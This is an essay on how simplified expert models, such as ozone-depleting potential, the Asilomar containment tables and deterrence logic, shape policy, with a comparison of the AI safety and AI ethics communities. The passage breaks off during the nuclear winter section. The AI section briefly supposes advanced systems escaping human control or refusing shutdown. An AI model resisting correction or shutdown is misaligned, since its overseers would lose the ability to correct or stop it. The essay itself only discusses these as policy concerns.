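# How simplified models of AI risk enter policy, and how expert communities shape which risks are named

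## How an expert model becomes a premise of policy

Governments that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on a fairly small number of experts to tell them what could go wrong. Few officials read the test results and technical papers themselves, and some of the arguments concern systems that nobody has built yet. Ministers and legislators usually receive a simplified model, meaning a description that keeps a few features of a problem and drops the rest. It can be a probability that AI will cause human extinction, an amount of computation above which the law treats a system as dangerous, a story about the next few years, or a comparison with nuclear weapons. Such a model becomes a premise of policy when officials stop examining it and base their decisions on it.

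Well before AI became a subject of policy, political scientists studied how officials adopt experts' models, mostly in arms control, economics and environmental protection. One of their best-known examples is the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### Why officials need simple models

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, traced the demand for expert models to uncertainty. Governments had taken on more technical work than their leaders could follow. He cites a count of roughly 850 ministries in 70 independent countries around 1950, and 2,500 in 140 countries by 1975. Drawing on the philosopher Jon Elster, Haas notes that leaders who face an unfamiliar problem can often list the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. Raw data would not help them much. They need someone to explain how the process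 works and what would probably follow from each course of action, and that person has to decide which parts of the process to leave out.

The ozone treaty contains a good specimen. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from cancer-causing ultraviolet light. Some of these chemicals do far more damage than others, so a treaty that limits them needs a common unit. Atmospheric scientists supplied one, the ozone-depleting potential (ODP):

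ODP of a gas = ozone lost over time per kilogram of that gas emitted ÷ ozone lost over time per kilogram of CFC-11 emitted

CFC-11 has a value of 1.0 by definition. The annexes printed in *The Montreal Protocol* (2019) give CFC-115 a value of 0.6 and halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, a value of 10. Governments multiply each chemical's tonnage by its value, so ten tonnes of CFC-115 count as six, and then add up the results within each group of chemicals.

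By this point, the model has been greatly simplified. In *Ozone Depletion Potentials, Global Warming Potentials, and Future Chlorine/Bromine Loading*, part of the 1994 international assessment of ozone science, Solomon, Wuebbles and colleagues pointed out that the standard index adds up damage over an infinite period and ignores other influences, such as the effect of carbon dioxide on stratospheric temperature. They explained that the index is still used because a ratio between two gases is less uncertain than a forecast of how much ozone the world will lose. If a model gets some piece of stratospheric chemistry wrong, the error tends to affect both gases, and much of it cancels in the ratio.

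The treaty's drafters simplified further. One of the later substitutes, HCFC-234, comes in sixteen molecular arrangements with estimated values from 0.01 to 0.28, and the treaty counts all of them at 0.28. This rule is crude but cautious, and it is published in a footnote. Another footnote marks the CFC values as estimates, subject to periodic review.

So a model is not flawed just because it is simple. The ODP gave negotiators a way to compare chemicals, which was what they needed, and its developers published its limits. A model does harm when officials use it to answer a question it was not designed for, or when people leave out the caveats as they pass it on.

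### Epistemic communities and the ozone treaty

Haas called the people who supply such models an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They may come from several disciplines, but they form a community because they share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

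The ozone scientists shared a causal belief, standards of evidence, a value and a policy aim. The causal belief developed in two steps, which Benedick (2005), formerly the chief American negotiator, described to the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone theorised that chlorine in the stratosphere could set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would carry chlorine there. Common standards of evidence took longer. From 1984 about 150 scientists of various nationalities spent more than a year on a joint assessment of nearly 1,100 pages, which gave governments whose positions had seemed irreconcilable one body of data to argue over. The shared value was concern for the ozone layer, which in Benedick's account outweighed national loyalties, and the policy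 aim was to restrict CFCs.

Haas used the same features to tell an epistemic community from an interest group. He argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, while a lobby would carry on. He mentions atmospheric scientists who stood by their findings against their employer's immediate commercial needs. European officials depended on outside knowledge just as the Americans did, but they took much of their data from chemical producers with a product to protect, such as ICI, Atochem and Hoechst. Benedick recalled that his delegation once came across an official European Community negotiating instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

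Haas's own study of the case, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), draws on more than 35 interviews as well as official files. Haas argues that the scientists and their allies in government worked partly by persuading individuals and partly by taking over the channels through which decisions were made. In his account, their most important success was shifting the positions of the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because that changed the situation every other government and firm faced. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), Falkner puts more weight on the companies, which he argues became central because ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution. The timing gives this view some support, since an alliance of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations opened.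 Haas also gives DuPont a large part, but he thinks the scientists helped to change its position.

None of this required the models to be right. Haas says explicitly that he is studying the influence of experts, and that consensus among them does not guarantee truth. The ozone models of the mid-1980s gave different, sometimes contradictory forecasts each time scientists refined them. They predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. Chemists knew of at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes in the stratosphere, and most models included no more than about 150 of them.

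The models also missed the Antarctic ozone hole. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay had fallen about 40 percent below its level in the 1960s. American and Japanese satellites had been measuring ozone over the same region, but their data had prompted no warning because programmers had set the computers to discard any reading too far below what the models allowed. Those discarded readings could have been used to correct the simplified models.

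Diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while most scientists still regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly. IGSD, an environmental policy institute, recounts in *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) that the parties first agreed to cut CFCs by half over twelve years and soon raised the target to a complete phase-out. They raised it because a review of all the measurements, published in March 1988, found that ozone had already thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The negotiators had provided for standing panels of experts to reassess the science, and over the following years the parties extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. The policy survived the model's failure largely because the treaty gave its parties a way to act on the correction.

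### Framing, timing and visions of the future

People who agreed on the chemistry of ozone loss could still disagree about what kind of problem it was. Framing a problem means presenting it so that some causes, victims and remedies stand out more than others. Late in the negotiations, opponents of controls inside the Reagan administration claimed that people could deal with the danger by wearing hats and sunglasses, which made it a matter of personal habits rather than one for chemical companies. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone loss was a "rich man's problem" that rich countries should solve. Benedick's side presented it as a danger to everybody that only a treaty could address.

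Timing also matters. The standard account of agenda-setting, the process by which some problems get officials' attention while others wait, comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three largely independent streams in government. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to believe need action, often after a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and keep promoting them, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and the public mood. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide, a policy window opens, usually briefly.

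Preparation matters because officials use the models already available when a policy window opens. Experts who finished a model two years earlier therefore have an advantage over those still working on a better one. Haas similarly argues that officials often look for experts only after a crisis, and that the crisis is sometimes the experts' own findings.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term sociotechnical imaginaries for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. An imaginary is broader than a frame, which organises one problem. It is a picture of the whole society that a technology is supposed to serve, and it affects which problems seem worth framing.

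### Two communities concerned with AI

Two loose communities, with some members in common, now offer officials competing accounts of what is dangerous about AI. The AI safety community is an overlapping set of researchers, funders, online forums and organisations whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced systems; Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have studied it as an epistemic community. Its members want policymakers to name loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system), AI-assisted weapons, and existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects). The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who work mainly on documented harms and want policymakers to name discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of workers, along with the companies and agencies responsible.

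In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the imaginaries behind these positions and a third by closely reading one manifesto from each camp. For existential risk, they chose a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects a superintelligent system with the wrong goals to wipe out humanity and calls for an international "off switch" on its development. For accelerationism, they chose the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sees the danger in stagnation and regulation and wants markets left free to build. For critics of present harms, they chose the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers want communities to help design the research that affects them and be paid for taking part, and defend the choice not to build a harmful system at all. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat the future as more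 or less fixed unless their own remedy is adopted.

One text per camp is thin evidence, and MIRI is considerably more pessimistic than much of the AI safety community. The comparison still helps show that each camp's choice of danger comes with a choice of who should have authority. MIRI favors international regulators, Andreessen favors entrepreneurs, and DAIR favors affected communities.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, rather than over values. The researchers used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast into separate premises, then looked for the points at which the two sides contradicted each other. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable,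 but they disagree about such things as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

The same study found that 76 percent of the guests' conclusions, across all topics, rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated, and that about a third of the causal premises were unstated. Podcast guests may argue differently from experts briefing ministers, and the researchers had to infer the missing premises. But if expert advice leaves out premises in a similar way, an official who receives only the conclusion will often lack the causal step that other experts dispute.

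Haas's concept of an epistemic community may not fit AI. In his scheme, members of such a community share interests and an agreed body of knowledge. If people share interests but their knowledge is disputed or absent, he classes them as an interest group, a social movement or a coalition of bureaucrats. Ozone scientists could send an aircraft into the stratosphere to measure chlorine, but nobody can yet take a comparable measurement of whether a future AI system would accept shutdown. Evidence that meets the AI safety community's own standards may therefore not persuade outsiders.

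### The difficulty of proving influence

Oldenburg and Papyshev see traces of the imaginaries in policy, including the European Union's AI Act, but concede that they cannot tell how the ideas got there. This gap is common. To close it, Haas argued, researchers would have to identify a community's members and their beliefs, trace what they did, show their effect on particular officials at particular times, and work out which credible alternatives dropped out as a result. He also wanted comparisons between countries where the experts were active and countries where they were not. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) observed that most researchers had studied only groups of scientists, and only single cases. One case in which experts succeeded cannot show what officials would have done without them.

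Some of the confusion comes from using the word "influence" for different things. An official may read a model, repeat it, write it into a document, or make it binding. Reading leaves little trace and commits the reader to nothing. An official who repeats a figure in a speech finds it useful but may never have opened the paper it came from. Writing the model into a strategy or a negotiating position gives it the government's authority, though officials can still drop it from the next draft. The US State Department gave controls on CFCs this kind of authority when it circulated principles for an ozone protocol in November 1986. Once a model is binding, even people who have never heard of it must comply. A manufacturer in a country that had joined the Montreal Protocol worked under limits that counted CFC-115 at 0.6, even if he disagreed with the chemistry behind that figure.

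These levels measure how far a model travelled, but they do not show that it changed anyone's mind, because officials choose their experts. Haas acknowledges that decision makers sometimes seek advice to legitimate a policy they already want, and that they can spread the blame if it goes wrong. Suppose a minister who favours export controls invites only researchers who favour them too. The resulting strategy may follow the researchers' paper line by line, but the match would show only that the minister chose researchers who already agreed. Haas adds that experts called in for political reasons may still steer the policy in a direction the politicians did not intend.

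Better evidence of expert influence comes from officials who changed position after hearing the experts, or who acted against their own clear interests. Comparing governments also helps. In 1986, American and European negotiators had access to the same ozone science but took opposite sides. That fits Haas's argument, since scientists had more influence in Washington and chemical companies had more in Brussels. It also fits the simpler explanation that European firms expected to lose more from a treaty. Emanuel Adler's account of nuclear arms control as the work of an epistemic community has to be weighed against similar explanations, and so does any claim that experts shaped AI policy.

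Five questions help to keep these matters apart in a particular case:

1. Who built the model, and who paid for the work?
2. What does it leave out, and did its makers say so?
3. Who carried it to officials, and had those officials already made up their minds?
4. What decision used it, and did officials read it, repeat it, write it down or make it binding?
5. What happened when the evidence changed?

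## How scientists defined the hazards of recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1977

The molecular biologists who first described the dangers of recombinant DNA wanted to do the experiments themselves, whereas the scientists who modelled ozone loss were describing a danger caused by other people's products. The biologists had the shared beliefs and policy aim that Haas looks for in an epistemic community, but they were also writing rules for their own laboratories. Between 1973 and 1976 they turned a vague worry into tables showing which rooms and bacteria each kind of experiment needed.

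### The technique and the first alarm

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. They cut the DNA with restriction enzymes, which are proteins that cut it at particular points. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends that pair with matching ends on another piece. Researchers then attach the foreign fragment to a vector, usually a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome), and put the result into a host cell. The host copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies. The preferred host was the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, many strains of which live in the human gut.

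The alarm began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing in 1971. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) recounts that Berg wanted to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Some batches of polio vaccine had contained the same virus, apparently without harming anyone. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plans at a workshop, and in June the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. He feared that genes from a tumour virus would end up in a bacterium that grows in people's intestines. Berg began asking other scientists what they thought.

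At the 1973 Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a scientific meeting in New Hampshire, a majority voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences to possible hazards. Singer and Soll (1973), the co-chairs, wrote that researchers might soon create new viruses with unpredictable behaviour, which could endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem and suggested that it also examine an existing hazard, the large-scale preparation of animal viruses.

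The committee, chaired by Berg, considered only the new technique. In July 1974 it published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee's reasoning followed a short causal chain: *E. coli* lives in people and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a new gene might spread with unpredictable effects. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists disputed the letter, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy*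 (Berg and Singer, 1995).

### Asilomar and the idea of containment

The letter's signatories had also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people chosen by the session chairmen, scientists doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts on its hazards. The National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation funded the meeting.

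At the end of the third day, the organisers drafted a statement. In the final session, the participants argued over it section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume with adequate containment.

The scientists at Asilomar agreed that containment should match the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of containment, from minimal to high. At the minimal level, researchers were to wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench. At the high level, they needed air locks, showers and filtered exhaust. The organisers considered biological barriers even more important. These were bacteria and vectors so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The organisers also wanted a few experiments postponed, such as cloning DNA from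 highly dangerous pathogens.

This definition of the hazard was workable but narrow. Under it, an experiment was dangerous to the extent that something might escape by accident, survive, spread and cause disease or ecological damage. The organisers admitted that they knew little about each of those steps. They had scant information on how laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and even less on whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. They called their risk levels interim assignments and expected to revise them both up and down.

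### A bird gene under the 1976 guidelines

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, issued guidelines on 23 June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes their two kinds of containment, physical and biological. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was ordinary good practice, P2 and P3 added safety cabinets and lower air pressure, and P4 was an isolated maximum-security facility. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the gut, with vectors that seldom spread. For EK2, researchers had to disable the bacterium or the vector further and prove in laboratory tests that they had done so. EK3 required confirmation in animals, including humans or other primates.

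Suppose a biologist in 1976 wanted to isolate a gene from a chicken. She could break up all of the bird's DNA, insert the fragments into bacteria and search for the colony that held her gene. Biologists called this a shotgun experiment. Since she could not know what else was in the mixture, she needed P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment. If she first purified the fragment until it made up 99 percent of the DNA, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, she could lower one of these by a level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she had a single, thoroughly characterised colony that she could show was harmless, P2 and EK1 were enough.

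The starting level depended on where the DNA came from:

| Source of the DNA in a shotgun experiment | Physical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants that are not toxic or diseased | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

For animals, the committee in effect used kinship with humans, which was easy to establish, as a proxy for danger, which nobody could measure. It reasoned that primate tissue might harbour viruses able to infect people, and that primate genes might function in the human body. In practice the rule for primates was stricter than it looks, because by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval. The work therefore required P4 facilities, and few existed.

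While the ozone-depleting potential rested on measured chemistry, Singer described the estimates of biological hazard as "conjectural and speculative". The committee responded by setting the levels high and promising to review them at least once a year.

According to NIH (1976), the guidelines bound the agency's own laboratories and the scientists it funded. Other federal agencies soon applied them to their grantees, but private companies could ignore them. Britain wrote broadly similar rules, which did not prohibit any experiment outright.

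### What the organisers set aside

In May 1975, three months after Asilomar, Baltimore (1975), one of the organisers, wrote to the US arms control agency that the potential for new biological weapons was "inherent" in the technique. He said the conference had not discussed this because the organisers were more concerned about public health. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they explicitly ruled the topic out. They knew it troubled many participants but feared an alarmist reaction, and they said the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. But Baltimore was writing to ask whether the treaty applied to recombinant DNA at all, so if that was their reason, they were less sure of it than they sounded. The model of the hazards therefore left out deliberate misuse, which is now a leading worry about AI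 and biology.

The organisers also left out the genetic modification of human beings. Berg and Singer later said the omission of the ethical and legal implications of genetic engineering was "deliberate", partly because time was short and partly because the applications seemed remote. The programme did have a session on ethical and legal concerns, but it brought the discussion back to accidents. One of the few non-scientists present recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that his job was to make the scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if an organism escaped and did harm. The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch quotes, described the focus as "on the means, not the ends".

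The organisers gave commercial use a little more attention. They warned that serious problems might arise once industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale. They postponed experiments above ten litres where the product might be harmful, and left other questions about commercial use for later.

The guest list helps to explain the meeting's agenda. The Boston-Cambridge chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had no representative there. Its members sent an open letter demanding public participation. The following year they surveyed laboratory technicians and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the people most likely to breathe in or swallow an experimental bacterium. Some lacked safety training or a clean place to eat.

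### Cambridge reopens the question

Outsiders joined the argument in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. In February 1976, Harvard advertised a public meeting about the "renovation" without mentioning recombinant DNA. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, a local newspaper ran a cover story in June, and a secretary showed it to Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had enjoyed fighting Harvard for years. Vellucci called hearings. He asked whether work that needed containment would not be safer in a P4 laboratory somewhere empty than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities, and what went down the drains.

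Scientists at Asilomar had based containment on the experiment itself, while Vellucci focused on where it was done, because the same leak would matter more beside houses and a daycare centre. His concern was still accidental escape, but tying the hazard to a location gave the city jurisdiction, since Massachusetts towns had broad powers over threats to public health.

The council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed residents to it, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun, a former mayor and two physicians. In his report for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had not chosen mostly biologists. The issue had reached the council because scientists disagreed about the hazards, he wrote, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views.

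In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions. The Harvard Crimson reported that both George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised the board's work. The council then banned P4 work and created a city biohazards committee. Cambridge also required safety training and, according to the National Library of Medicine, seats for laboratory technicians on the universities' own committees. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge now forbade research that was legal under NIH rules.

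The board did not take up everything Asilomar had left out, and its members said the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside their charge. They showed that lay people could judge a technical safety case, but they judged it largely in the scientists' terms.

### The evidence and the loosening of the rules

By late 1977 researchers had done more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and seen no sign of harm. Modified bacteria generally competed poorly with their unmodified relatives. Specialists in infectious disease largely agreed that E. coli K-12 could not colonise the gut, and that a bit of foreign DNA would not turn it into a pathogen. Biologists were also finding that combinations of genes thought to be new could arise in nature.

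NIH relaxed the guidelines as this evidence accumulated. Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments were no longer regulated, that good high schools taught the technique, and that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. They conceded that the scientists who had seen no risk in 1975 had been right. Like the ozone treaty, the policy provided for revision, so it could be corrected when the model behind it proved faulty, though here the model had exaggerated the danger.

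All of this concerns laboratory accidents. A harmless record with K-12 is of little use in predicting what a government might do with the technique on purpose, or in deciding whether anyone should alter human embryos.

### Responsible self-government or a narrow frame

Berg and Singer make the best case for the scientists. Researchers warned of the risks themselves, before anyone had been hurt, and stopped work that could have made their reputations. They began with strict rules and relaxed them in response to evidence, whereas governments often regulate only after a disaster and then keep the rules long after the danger has passed. Congress never passed restrictive legislation, and medicine gained new hormones and vaccines. The narrow agenda can also be defended, because safety was the urgent question in 1975 and the people in the room could help to answer it. If the meeting had also taken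 on weapons, human heredity and patents in under four days, it might have settled nothing.

Susan Wright, a historian who published *Molecular Politics* in 1994, thinks the narrow focus served the scientists' interests. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, she calls Asilomar "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, which meant the organisers had to exclude the most fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses. There is some support for her view. The signatories of the Berg letter had asked NIH for a committee to write guidelines seven months before anyone met to debate the matter, and *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that scientists had feared a public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. In her book, Wright also rejects the idea that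 policy simply followed the facts. Considerable uncertainty remained as the controls were relaxed, and by then companies were interested in the technique.

Benjamin Hurlbut worries more about the precedent Asilomar set. In a 2025 article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argues that Asilomar's real legacy is scientists' habit of regulating themselves and expecting public trust in return. He says this can secure their autonomy for a while but eventually breeds "reactive distrust". *CRISPR Democracy*, which he wrote with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha for *Issues in Science and Technology*, warns against treating a mythical version of Asilomar as the model for governing gene editing.

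The two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests, since Berg and Singer themselves say that the omissions were deliberate. They disagree about whether scientists may choose the question when the answer affects everyone. Wright and Hurlbut have the stronger argument on this point in the case of weapons, because the organisers recognised the danger and still kept it off the agenda. Their claims about motive are harder to prove, because scientists who cared only about public safety might have drawn up much the same programme.

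Scheffler's history undercuts the fear that outside control would cripple the field. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge despite its strict ordinance, partly because, as an executive put it, the battle there "has been fought", while neighbouring towns without rules were less predictable. The ordinance was not the only attraction, since Harvard and MIT were nearby, but by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own regulations, and the area had the world's densest biotechnology cluster.

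About 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark fifty years since the 1975 meeting. Luis Campos, the historian who led the planning, told them that people remember the original in three incompatible ways: as a model of ethical self-governance, as a needless disruption of research, and as an elitist exercise in exclusion (*A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Rice Magazine). Some people hold more than one of these views. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) called the 1975 meeting and the guidelines that followed "a remarkable success story", although they thought its fears had been greatly overstated. Yet Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told a reporter that he had come to believe researchers should not be the only ones to decide how science moves forward (Michigan Public, 2025). He said that so few people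 did this work in 1975 that they could more or less keep it under control, but that the tools are now cheap and widespread.

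## Nuclear deterrence models, the ABM Treaty and nuclear winter

The biologists at Asilomar could test whether their bacteria survived outside a laboratory, but nobody could run an experiment on nuclear war, so the people who advised governments about it relied on abstract models. Two of these models reached the top of government during the Cold War. Strategists reasoned that missile defences could make war more likely, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. In 1983 atmospheric scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could freeze much of the world. President Reagan, the Pentagon and Soviet officials all used that calculation, but no government turned it into a rule.

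### Why a shield could be dangerous

Much of the reasoning about missiles came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that began as an air force project after the Second World War and now also works on AI. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) says RAND and its affiliates took about fifteen years to produce the vocabulary that made it possible to govern nuclear weapons: deterrence, crisis stability and second-strike capability.

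Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb an attack and still hit back. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician at RAND, studied how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers and missiles, and his work made second-strike capability the institute's main concern. A large force that an enemy can destroy on the ground is a poor deterrent. It may also provoke a war, because the enemy has a reason to attack it and its owner has a reason to launch before losing it.

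Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked at RAND and then at Harvard, treated the two superpowers as players in a game. Their interests conflicted, but neither wanted a war that both would lose. Schelling cared less about how many weapons each side had than about whether either would gain by striking first in a crisis. If each government fears an attack, and striking first would reduce its losses, fear alone can start the war. Deterrence is stable when neither side has an incentive to strike first.

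This leads to the odd conclusion that missile defences can make a first strike more attractive. Say two countries, A and B, have 1,000 missiles each, and A strikes first and destroys all but 100 of B's. If A has no defences, B can hit back with all 100, and A has gained little by attacking. If A has a defence that stops 95 percent of incoming missiles, only five get through.

| What B launches at A | Missiles that land if A has no defence | Missiles that land if A's defence is 95 percent effective |
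|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, in a first strike | 1,000 | 50 |
| The 100 that survive A's first strike | 100 | 5 |

With the defence in place, A suffers 50 hits if it waits and B attacks, but five if it attacks first. A's leaders may decide that they could survive five. B's leaders can make the same calculation, so in a crisis they have a reason to launch early. In calmer times they have a reason to build more missiles, because 2,000 would now have to survive A's first strike for 100 to hit A.

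The example leaves out almost everything else about a war, including accidents, third countries and disagreements within either government, and it assumes that both sides know exactly how well the defence works. The result also depends on what the interceptors protect. If B placed them around its missile silos instead of its cities, more of its missiles would survive, and by the same logic A would have less reason to attack.

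### How the idea reached Washington and Moscow

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) makes the fullest case that this reasoning changed policy. He argues that an American epistemic community worked out the theory of arms control, that the US government selected it as its basis for negotiation, and that the theory then spread to the Soviet Union and into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. He describes the community as several factions with enough in common to oppose their rivals, who included strategists with plans for fighting a nuclear war and campaigners for complete disarmament.

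Many of the ideas entered government with the people who held them. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, was staff director of a 1957 study for President Eisenhower. Wiesner recalled, in a passage Adler quotes, that the study convinced him the United States could not really protect its people in a nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union was prepared to match its efforts. He later became President Kennedy's science adviser. Adler reports that most senior military officers, however, found the theories "odd" because they seemed to imply that American missiles should perhaps not even be aimed at Soviet forces.

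Soviet officials were even harder to persuade. American and Soviet scientists had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private discussions about nuclear weapons, and the Americans used them to argue against missile defences. In June 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it, saying that defensive weapons saved lives and that offensive weapons were the ones to worry about.

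Five years later his government signed the treaty. It allowed each country to defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In the preamble, the two governments declared, much as the strategists had argued, that limits on missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

### Whether the model caused the treaty

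The Soviet reversal fits Adler's account, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as cost. Interceptors were expensive, and an enemy could overwhelm them more cheaply by adding warheads or decoys. Two governments that wanted to save money could have made the same agreement without any theory of crisis stability. Even Wiesner changed his mind as much because the defence would be futile as because it might tempt someone to strike first.

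American politics is another possible explanation. In the late 1960s people who lived near the proposed sites protested against them, and in August 1969 the programme survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. President Nixon's negotiators were offering to limit a system that Congress might have cancelled anyway.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that the treaty's creators and supporters used it to advance disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. Officials who wanted fewer weapons could support the treaty, as could those who had read Schelling or simply wanted to stop the Soviet Union from building more interceptors, so it is impossible to tell from the text whose reasons prevailed.

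Adler's case is strongest on the content of the treaty. Cost explains why both governments might have stopped building missile defences, but it less easily explains why they promised each other to leave most of their own people undefended indefinitely and called this a way to prevent war. The strategists probably supplied the form of the agreement and a respectable reason for it, while cost and domestic politics made both governments willing to sign.

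Some readers have taken a stronger claim than this from Adler. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, recommends his study as evidence that expert communities can greatly influence powerful institutions. It describes the arms controllers as similar in many ways to effective altruists.

### Nuclear winter in a single column of air

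By the early 1980s the superpowers had far more warheads than deterrence seemed to require, and strategists had given little thought to how fires from a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how far smoke from a million square kilometres of burning forest would dim the sun, and suggested that burning cities might produce even more smoke, according to Physics Today. They did not calculate the effect on temperature, but Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist in Los Angeles, read their paper and saw that the loss of sunlight could cause severe cooling. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), Turco coined the term.

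He worked out the effect with Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the group became known by its initials, TTAPS. They argued that nuclear explosions would set cities alight and the fires would send up black soot. High in the atmosphere, the soot would absorb sunlight, warming the air there and leaving the ground below dark and cold. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain and can stay for years.

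In *Nuclear Winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) adapted models built to study volcanic eruptions. They treated the atmosphere as one-dimensional, a single column of air divided into layers, and calculated how sunlight and heat would pass through the smoke. A column can represent radiation in some detail, but it has no winds, so it cannot show smoke gathering over one region and missing another, or sea air warming a frozen coast.

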